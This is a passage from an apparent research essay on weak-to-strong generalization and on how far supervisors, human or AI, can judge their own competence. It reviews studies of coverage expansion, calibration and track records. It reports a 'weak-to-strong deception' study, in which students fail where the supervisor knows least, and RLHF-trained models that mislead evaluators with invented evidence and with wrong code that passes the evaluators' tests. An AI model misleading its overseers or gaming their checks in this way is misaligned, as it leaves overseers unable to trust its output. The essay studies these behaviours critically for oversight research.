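A theory has to connect unlabeled questions to labeled ones to explain anything about them. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) connect them by similarity. They divide all questions into a covered set $S$, which the supervisor labels, and an uncovered set $T$, which it doesn't. The student trains only on $S$. Lang et al. want to explain why students often correct wrong labels in $S$ and why students often do well on $T$ too, which the paper calls coverage expansion.

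Their example is a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by looking at the same two words, but it then copies every mistake on the labeled reviews $S$ and can only guess on the unlabeled reviews $T$. A student trained on the same labels but built on a pretrained model's embeddings does better on both sets, because it groups reviews by meaning and can't easily isolate those two words.

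The theory gives each question a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and assumes that the student usually answers neighbours alike. It also needs the neighbours to be in the right places. For two sets of questions $A$ and $B$, the expansion condition is

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

for every group $U$ in $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it. $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of the group. If $B$ is the uncovered set and $A$ is the correctly labelled part of the covered set, the condition means that every sizeable group of uncovered questions has enough correctly labelled neighbours. The larger $c$ is, the more neighbours there are. Strictly, the condition only has to hold for groups of questions that the student could get wrong together.

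Suppose the developer has ten labelled questions on contracts and ten unlabelled ones on tenancy agreements. The right answer to all twenty is "yes", and all ten labels are correct. If each tenancy question is a neighbour of a different contract question, any three tenancy questions have three labelled neighbours, and the condition holds for any $c$ below 1. A student that gives neighbours the same answer can get three tenancy questions wrong only by contradicting three labels, which training discourages.

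Suppose the tenancy questions are replaced with ten on murder, whose only neighbours are each other. They have no labelled neighbours, so the condition fails for every positive $c$. The student can get all ten wrong and still fit every label. In an intermediate case, all ten unlabelled questions have the same contract question as their only labelled neighbour, and getting all ten wrong contradicts just one label.

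### How the bound works

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of covered labels that are wrong, $d$ the share of covered labels that the student disagrees with, and $m$ the share of uncovered questions that it gets wrong. In the simplest case, the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and every group of uncovered questions, whatever its size, has enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled questions, with the same $c$.

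Each mistake on an uncovered question then spreads to its correctly labelled neighbours, so the student disagrees with at least a share $cm$ of the right labels. Its correct answers spread in the same way to wrongly labelled neighbours, so it disagrees with at least $c(1-m)$ of the wrong labels. Adding these up gives

$$d \ge (1-\alpha)\,cm + \alpha\,c(1-m)$$

and rearranging gives a limit on the student's error:

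$$m \le \frac{d - c\alpha}{c\,(1 - 2\alpha)}$$

Suppose 10% of the covered labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 14% of them. If $c$ is 1, the student gets at most 5% of the uncovered questions wrong. If $c$ is 0.5, the limit is 22.5%, and if $c$ is 0.1, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The limit also depends on label accuracy. If $c$ is 1 but 40% of the labels are wrong, a student that disagrees with 44% of them could get up to 20% of the uncovered questions wrong.

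Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. They used paraphrases as neighbours, and the student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's embeddings. The table gives the worst result from five training runs.

| True sentiment | Wrong labels, covered reviews | Student's errors, covered reviews | Student's errors, uncovered reviews | Theoretical limit, uncovered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
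| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% | 33% |

The student did much better than guessing on both positive and negative uncovered reviews. It corrected the supervisor's labels only on negative reviews, and the theory correctly separated the two cases. These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset with a two-word supervisor. The researchers also had no practical way to find the group with the fewest neighbours, so they took the worst case among several trained students and may have overestimated $c$.

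Measuring $c$ this way requires correct answers, which the developer doesn't have for questions with no trusted label. So the developer can use the condition to understand why extending biology labels to law is risky, but not to determine how risky it is.

It does suggest that the two main kinds of selection leave different gaps. If a developer drops a whole domain, most of the missing questions have neighbours that are missing too. A filter that drops individual questions leaves more labelled neighbours around each gap, so coverage expansion should be easier. The advantage disappears if the remaining labels are wrong across an entire topic, since the missing questions on that topic then have only wrongly labelled neighbours. (None of this was tested; it is an inference from the condition.)

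### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

Some correct labels help a student far more than others do on questions beyond its supervisor's ability. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) build on the expansion theory to explain which ones. They distinguish easy patterns, which both the student and the supervisor can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use.

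In the film reviews, the word "incredible" is an easy pattern and subtle praise is a hard one. The student learns the hard pattern from reviews that contain both. A review that says only "Incredible!" gets a correct label but teaches the student nothing new. When a review also contains subtle praise, the supervisor still labels it correctly because of the easy word, and the student learns that subtle praise goes with a positive label. The student can then judge reviews that contain only subtle praise, which the supervisor can't label reliably.

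The number of these overlap examples therefore limits how well the student learns the hard pattern. If 6,000 labels are reliable but only 200 belong to overlap examples, the student has only those 200 to learn the hard pattern from.

Shin and colleagues classed questions as hard-only if the supervisor had low confidence on them. Among the rest, they counted a question as overlap if its embedding closely matched that of a hard-only question. They then trained students on sets with different proportions of overlap examples. In one group of tests, a language model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on 19 datasets. In another, Snorkel's label model was the supervisor on 9 datasets.

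Students generally improved as the proportion of overlap examples rose, but the pattern varied between datasets. Where overlap examples were scarce or hard to detect, students could do worse than their supervisor. One reason is that a training set made up mostly of overlap examples has to be small if few exist. The detection method also relies on the supervisor's confidence, so it would make errors if the supervisor were confidently wrong about hard questions.

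A simulation gives clearer evidence because the researchers controlled which patterns each example contained. They started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples, then added overlap examples, which contain both patterns, five at a time. Most of the student's gain over its supervisor came on hard-only examples, where the supervisor was guessing. On easy-only examples, the student started below its supervisor and caught up only as more overlap examples were added.

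Coverage and retained accuracy don't fully describe a filter. If two filters kept the same number of labels with the same accuracy, the one that kept more overlap examples would probably produce a better student. Sorting by subject could easily discard these examples. Some medical-negligence questions, for instance, depend on a medical fact that the biology supervisor gets right, so it could label them correctly while the student learned the legal reasoning. A developer who drops every question categorized as law loses them.

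### From easy questions to hard ones

Training a student on easy questions with correct labels and testing it on harder ones measures how much covariate shift in difficulty hurts performance when no label is wrong. The largest models that Burns and colleagues tested often performed well despite this shift, but newer results are mixed.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models of several families and sizes. Training on one level helped much less as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. A filter that removes only the hardest questions may therefore do little harm, while one that keeps only the easiest could do a lot.

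*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on difficulty. In tasks such as planning, where a model might train on three-step problems and be tested on five-step ones, training only on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with almost every method. The exception was plain supervised fine-tuning, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. Reinforcement learning did best. But training on one representation of a procedure barely improved performance on another, and sometimes reduced it. Questions with no trusted label may therefore be a bigger problem when they look different from the labelled ones than when they are just longer.

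### Misleading features, unbalanced data and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to get correct answers on hard questions that have no trusted labels. The first is to train the student on an easier task with correct labels and rely on it to generalise. The second is to look for a signal already inside the model, without using labels. Their methods included prompts and probes. For the easy task, they trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another.

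They argue that standard tests make these methods look too good because truth is usually the most prominent feature of the data, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without each of these advantages.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B received pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, with an irrelevant feature added at random to one solution in each pair. In one version, the prompt reported that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to the solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably more prominent to the models than the other two features. That is worrying for selective trust, because human labels contain this kind of information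 about what a respected person believes.

The second test used sequences of ten computer commands, and some sequences downloaded and ran a malicious program. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUC above 0.75 at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. That probe was not trained on the unbalanced data, and it reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while a method trained on balanced data reached 0.75.

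In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length. Compared with training on balanced data, two unsupervised probes did about as well or better on maths problems when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. A filter can create this kind of imbalance, as in the negligence example, where every remaining label was "liable".

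The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. The result is 50% if the scores are distributed identically on both kinds of question, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method that worked without correct labels for these questions scored below 60%, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths.

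The reasons differed between methods. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics. Another, which repeatedly used the model's own answers as examples in its prompt, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A developer who filled gaps in the training data with a student's confident answers could therefore add hundreds of political opinions as if they were facts.

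### How much combining methods helped

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improvement. One was to train a probe on the easy labels and the unlabelled hard questions together, hoping that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The other was to combine up to 256 probes, in case some of them tracked the truth. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task.

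These methods sometimes did better. Combinations of one type of probe were the only methods that didn't favour political leaning over factual correctness when judging political statements, but they didn't solve the similar problem with toxicity in news comments. No method did well on all three challenges.

The researchers also gave the unsupervised probes an advantage by using correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have, to choose which end of each probe meant "true". But they didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, and some of the data was artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. A student trained on many trusted labels for closely related questions might do better.

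### Do students behave worse where the supervisor knows less?

A student could also behave well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception. They used a weaker model's labels to train students to prefer harmless replies, then repeated the training with a conflicting objective added. In one version, the student got an extra reward for harmful choices. In a more realistic one, it also trained on examples of helpful replies, which sometimes conflict with harmlessness.

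The deception score is based on the questions that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. It is the share of these questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 75% and the supervisor gave it less. When the models learned to score replies, the deception scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose with the gap in ability between the student and the supervisor.

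The experiment shows that conflicting objectives cause some losses in the area where the supervisor would be least likely to notice them, but not that the student can identify that area. A score above zero is expected even if the losses are random, because some questions always fall there. Yang and colleagues point out that the score grew faster than the area as students became stronger in an example with one supervisor, and they take this as evidence that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

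There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. In the version with the extra reward for harmful choices, suppose the supervisor gives the harmless reply a probability of $p$, while the student currently prefers the harmful one. The standard reward has a weight of 0.5, and for a student on the harmful side the combined loss is lowest when its probability for the harmless reply is

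$$\frac{p}{1 + 0.5}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, this is 0.6, so training moves the student back to the harmless reply. If $p$ is 0.6, this is 0.4, and the student stays with the harmful one. The dividing line is $p = 0.75$, which is also the threshold for deciding whether the supervisor knows the answer. So the training objective tends to preserve harmful choices on exactly the questions scored as unknown to the supervisor, and the student doesn't need to know what its supervisor knows for this to happen.

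This calculation treats each training question separately, whereas the researchers measured the score on new questions. The pattern also appeared in their later experiments, where the calculation doesn't apply because the student was given only the supervisor's choices, not its probabilities. However, a supervisor's choices are more often wrong where it is unsure, so the student may favor its right answers there by a narrower margin and lose them first. A useful control would compare questions on which the student was equally sure before the conflict. If losses were still concentrated where the supervisor was least sure, the case for deception would be stronger.

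Yang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour without a conflicting objective and found a similar pattern, but they acknowledge that they can't separate it from the effect of wrong labels. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

In one test, they trained students only on labels that were both correct and confident, alongside the helpfulness examples, and this didn't reduce the deception score. They suggest that the student may infer what its supervisor knows from the kinds of examples it receives. Covariate shift seems a more likely explanation. Removing the doubtful questions leaves them without harmlessness labels, so there is less to counteract the helpfulness training on those questions. The deception score fell somewhat when a model of intermediate ability learned from the supervisor and then taught the student.

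Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, followed this up by testing four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two sets of preference data. They measured the share of a student's errors that it made confidently while the supervisor was nearly undecided. Of the statistics they compared, the variance of the student's confidence was the best warning sign of these errors. Some of that link probably follows from how the measure is defined, because a student whose confidence varies widely will tend to make more confident errors.

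This test doesn't replicate the earlier claim, because it didn't introduce a conflicting objective or compare the student's behavior before and after one. A student that had simply learned the wrong answer to a question its supervisor couldn't judge would count as deceptive on this measure.

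## Whether overseers can know where their competence ends

The easiest way to find out where a supervisor is reliable would be to ask it. If it could name the questions it can't judge, the developer would be spared most of the work of estimating its reliability. But there is a serious argument that no overseer, human or machine, can do this.

### The sceptical argument

1. To use an overseer's labels selectively, someone has to find the questions on which the overseer is reliable.
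2. Judging whether your own answer is right takes much the same skill as finding the right answer.
3. Mistakes that are beyond an overseer's skill therefore feel like correct answers.
4. So an overseer can't find the limits of its competence from within.

Suppose an overseer has misread a statute. When it checks its answer to a legal question, it applies the same misreading again and finds nothing wrong.

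The developer needs to identify only part of the overseer's competence region, provided that part is large enough to be useful, and someone other than the overseer can identify it. But any method has to exclude the questions on which the overseer is confidently wrong, and the argument implies that the overseer can't help find those.

### Do people who answer badly know it?

The best-known evidence that judging and answering take the same skill comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argued that someone who can't write a grammatical sentence can't recognise one either, and so won't notice their own errors. They tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to rate themselves. The table shows the lowest-scoring quarter of students on each test.

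| Test | Actual percentile | Own estimate | Questions right | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (rating jokes as comedians do) | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic (law-school admission questions) | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

In a follow-up closer to what an overseer does, the best and worst grammar students each graded five other students' tests. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average for the best students and 0.37 for the worst. Seeing better answers than their own didn't lead the worst students to lower their opinion of themselves.

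Critics object that much of the pattern in the table is statistical. As the blog Replication Index explains the objection, unless people know their own performance perfectly, the lowest scorers are bound to overestimate themselves and the highest scorers to underestimate themselves. A simple formula shows how far this goes. Suppose everyone, skilled or not, estimates their percentile as

$$\text{estimate} = 66 + 0.2 \times (\text{actual} - 50)$$

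plus some random error. People at the 12th percentile then put themselves at the 58th on average, as the students did for humour. People at the 88th put themselves at the 74th. Kruger and Dunning argued against the statistical explanation partly because the bottom quarter misjudged themselves by nearly four times as much as the top quarter. The formula gives a ratio of more than three, even though everyone in it has equally little insight and is equally optimistic.

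In a review summarised in The Psychologist, McIntosh and Della Sala add that the typical study uses the same test to sort people by skill and to measure how far they misjudge that skill. Someone who scores low because of a bad day therefore ends up in the bottom group and also looks overconfident.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tried to avoid such problems. They compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with measured intelligence and found that the errors were about equally large at every level of ability. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, replies that this result probably comes from how they converted people's answers into IQ points, so it is still an open question whether the size of the errors depends on ability.

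The objection offers little support for selective trust, because if it is right, neither skilled nor unskilled people have special insight into their own performance. On the law-school questions, the students estimated on average that they had 13.3 right, close to the actual average of 12.9, but the correlations between their actual scores and their various self-estimates were only 0.05 to 0.19. A developer who asked these students how well they had done would have learned roughly the group's average but almost nothing about which students to trust.

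Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is their best answer to the critics. After the card puzzles, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve them, then looked at their old answers again. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their average estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The test scores had not changed, so a statistical artefact can't explain the difference.

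### Doubting a subject and doubting an answer

The training experiment doesn't show that the students had learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On average, they correctly marked 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, but almost all of their answers were wrong, so marking every answer wrong would have scored 9.7. They may have learned only that their whole method was mistaken.

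An overseer can know that a subject is beyond it without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The supervisor in the running example could know that it is weak in law and still get 45% of the law questions wrong. If it told the developer this, the developer could drop the law labels, but the 600 wrong biology labels would remain because the supervisor can't identify them.

For particular answers, the sceptical argument is nearly true by definition. A sincere supervisor that knew its answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong would give the other answer, so every wrong label it gives the developer is one it failed to recognise as wrong. It can still doubt some of its answers, and the filters described earlier depend on those doubts, but it can't doubt a mistake it has no reason to suspect.

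The argument is much weaker for whole subjects. Kruger and Dunning point out that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an engine. People overestimate themselves where they know enough to produce an answer that seems right. If so, an overseer's reports about its own competence should be most reliable for subjects far outside its knowledge and least reliable for subjects it half knows. The supervisor in the running example half knows law, as many educated people do.

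### When an expert's confidence means something

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had mostly studied the failures of expert intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on two conditions: the situation has to contain reliable cues to the right answer, and the expert needs enough practice to learn them.

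Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share price would already have changed the price. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and since he didn't wash his hands, he was giving them the disease.

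They conclude that intuition feels the same whether it comes from real skill or from a misleading shortcut. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so weak, redundant evidence can make someone very sure. This supports the claim that mistakes can feel like correct answers, even to experts.

The risk is highest at the edge of an expert's field. Auditors who are good at judging hard figures, such as money owed to a company, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think nearly all professional expertise is uneven in this way. A developer who sorts questions by profession will therefore trust professionals on some tasks they have never had a chance to learn.

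They also give a reason for hope by noting that recognising an unfamiliar situation is part of real expertise. A developer can check their two conditions without knowing any of the answers. If an overseer has judged thousands of similar cases and regularly found out how they ended, its confidence is probably informative. The developer should give its confidence little weight if nobody ever learns whether its judgements were right, because it has had no chance to acquire the skill.

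Consistency is no better than confidence as a sign of competence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five people to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The people's labels had "perfect consistency" but were right on only 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 other pairs. For this task, the paper's consistency rule is that a person shouldn't prefer A to B and also B to A, and someone who always follows the same stereotype will easily meet it. "Perfect consistency" probably doesn't mean that the five people agreed with each other, because identical labels would have been right on a whole number of the 48 pairs, and 53.8% of 48 isn't a whole number.

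### Evaluators misled by a trained model

The students in Kruger and Dunning's experiments judged answers that nobody had designed to impress them, but human overseers of AI often judge answers from a model that has learned to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce whatever people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's judgements of a model's output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The table compares their judgements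 before and after the model's RLHF training, in per cent.

| Task and training reward | All judgements that were wrong, before | After | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

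Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the readers ended up less accurate than chance. Neither group was careless, since the readers used all of their time before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models had learned to present wrong answers more convincingly. They invented or selected evidence, kept their arguments consistent and wrote programs that were harder to read. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, those models misled people far less often.

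These evaluators' region of competence shrank even though the questions stayed the same. A supervisor's reliability in judging a student's answers depends on how the student writes them as well as on the subject. An overseer who knew before training exactly where their competence ended could be badly wrong about it afterwards.

The evaluators also stated how confident they were. After training, the readers were more often completely sure that a wrong answer was right. The programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence instead, perhaps because they knew that such programs often contain hidden errors. That would be another case of someone doubting the subject and still accepting the wrong answer. (The payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities.)

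The study used small models that are now old, and its evaluators worked under short time limits. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. But newer models can presumably argue much better for a wrong answer, so it is risky to assume the problem has shrunk.

### Language models predicting their own success

An AI overseer might know its own limits better than a person does. In an early and fairly hopeful result, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The paper also introduced the P(IK) score, which Lang and colleagues later used to choose labels. Newer studies test whether a model can predict its success on a task.

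In the simplest experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only Anthropic's Claude models improved steadily from weaker to stronger versions.

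Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work through a long task. They had ten models fix real software problems in up to 70 steps and asked for a new estimate of success after each step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative, but they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they were failing. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

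Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three stronger models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. It made this estimate before the attempt, after reading the finished code, or after reading the code with instructions to look for bugs. (As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.)

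| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly worse at predicting success after reading the code than before the attempt, even though they had more information. With 100 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because a technical detail would be hard to get right without documentation. After reading a plausible solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

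These results again show that a developer can know a model fails most tasks of a certain kind and still have little idea which of its answers are wrong. The average estimate was far too high, but a simple rescaling cut the GPT model's calibration error from 42 points to 1. Rescaling can't change which solutions the model is more confident in, so the AUC stays at 0.58. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, keeping only the half of the solutions with the higher estimates would raise the success rate from 35% to only about 40%.

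The same thing happened when a copy of the model followed an attempt in progress. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in the Sonnet models. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, which could explain the difference. It could also be because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to judge the attempt and look for signs of confusion.

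Both studies are about programming, and there is less evidence on other subjects. Cash and colleagues (2025), cited by Barkan and colleagues, found that models predicted their own accuracy on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. Self-knowledge may also fail to carry over between subjects, as it did when Lang and colleagues' classifier moved from science questions to maths. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the copies that judged finished code couldn't run it, so a reviewer with full access would probably do better. All of these models have stronger successors, but Barkan and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that stronger models know their limits better.

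### Track records

The sceptical argument applies only to an overseer trying to find the limits of its own competence. A developer can still look for those limits, most obviously by comparing the overseer's past judgements with what turned out to be true.

Kahneman and Klein recommend judging people by their history of learning a predictable task, not by how sure they feel. Kahneman had learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. So the developer should use the overseer's record directly, rather than rely on the overseer to become less confident after seeing it.

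Some models do learn from their record. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth job, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. Even the models that became more cautious still predicted success more than half the time.

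After seeing from its record that it often failed at jobs of this kind, Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer of them, but it did not get better at predicting which ones it could do. Because its estimates were slightly better than chance, it was on average less likely to succeed at the jobs it declined than at the ones it accepted. If it accepts half the jobs and succeeds on 60% of those, it earns 10 cents per job offered.

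An overseer can build a track record in a domain only if enough of its questions are eventually settled, which can take many years. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which it took about fifteen years to become clear that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. A good record on questions that people can settle may not carry over to questions that nobody can ever check, for which no record is possible.

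An evaluator's record also goes out of date when the student learns to win approval. Suppose half of a student's programs are correct, and an evaluator approves 80% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the approved programs are correct. If training raises the share of wrong programs approved to 48%, roughly as it did in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, only 62.5% of the approved programs are correct, but a developer relying on the old record would still expect 73%.

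### Checked samples

The developer could instead have someone check a random sample of the overseer's current judgements. This gives an up-to-date error rate, and an error bound if the sample is large enough. However, the checker must be more reliable than the overseer.

Sometimes getting the correct answer only requires more time and effort. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' reading task, the evaluators had three minutes, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For programs, an average of 34 tests per problem determined the correct verdict, and the evaluators wrote only a few of their own. Many of the questions beyond these evaluators could therefore be checked, but only slowly. A developer who can't run a slow check on every training example can still run it on a few hundred.

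The sample has to come from the student's answers after training, and the check has to differ from the one the student learned to pass. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

When no person can check the answer however long they take, a developer could try an automatic detector. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a probe that reads a model's internal activity, but it was hardly better than guessing on the model trained to win approval. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code (AUC 0.993) from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Without a working detector or a better-informed person, sampling can't measure the error rate.

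### Disagreement between judges

Disagreement gives some information even when nobody knows the answer. If two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates have to add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. In the earlier example with three supervisors, the first two disagreed on 46.5% of law questions. At least one of them must therefore be wrong on 23% or more. (The first was in fact wrong on 45% and the second on 15%.)

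This minimum holds even if the judges share many mistakes. It can show that a domain is beyond at least one of the judges, but not that the domain is within their competence, because two judges who have learned the same wrong rule agree on every question the rule covers.

Kaddour and colleagues found that three models often agreed incorrectly about whether they would succeed at software tasks. Before attempting the tasks, all three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Since each model was predicting its own success, an agreement may have counted as correct only if all three predictions were right, which would make 13% a strict measure. When the models instead looked for bugs in finished code, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Incorrect agreements therefore fell from about 76 tasks in 100 to 27. Some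 of that drop could come from seeing finished code rather than from looking for bugs.

Disagreement between evaluators can become less useful for spotting errors when a student learns to win their approval. Suppose two evaluators make mistakes independently and each approves 48% of wrong programs. They will disagree on about half of the wrong programs, which gives the developer plenty of warning. If further training of the student raises each evaluator's approval rate for wrong programs to 90%, they will disagree on only 18%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so evaluators with no connection to each other can still be vulnerable to the same persuasion.

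### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some tasks, judging an answer doesn't take the same skill as finding it. Kahneman and Klein use the puzzle of finding one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" is right. Kruger and Dunning accept that people can judge what they can't do when the task needs something besides knowledge. For example, a basketball coach can judge a dunk without being able to do one.

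When answers are easy to check, an overseer can reliably judge work well beyond what it could do alone, and it can know this, because the check shows whether the answer works. But a developer can't assume that an overseer will check an answer just because checking is easy. Kahneman and Klein describe a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic show that this would make the total $1.20, yet about half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

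Checks like these are complete, meaning that no wrong answer can pass. A student trained to win approval could argue brilliantly for 10 cents, but that answer would still fail the arithmetic check. Many other checks are only partial. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass five tests and still be wrong.

A partial check is more useful when the checker looks for faults than when it looks for confirmation. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a model reviewing a one-line fix gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for problems, the model noticed that a later part of the program would discard the new information, and it lowered its estimate to 25%. The fix did fail. Across all the tasks, Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed solutions than for successful ones when looking for bugs, though these differences could be due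 to chance. The GPT model lowered its estimates equally for both, so it got no better at telling them apart.

Partial checks fail most easily when the student has learned to pass them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model that wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although it had never seen those tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluator's first test, so the worse program looked better. To avoid this, the evaluator would have needed to know which cases the tests left out, and that can take as much skill as writing the program.
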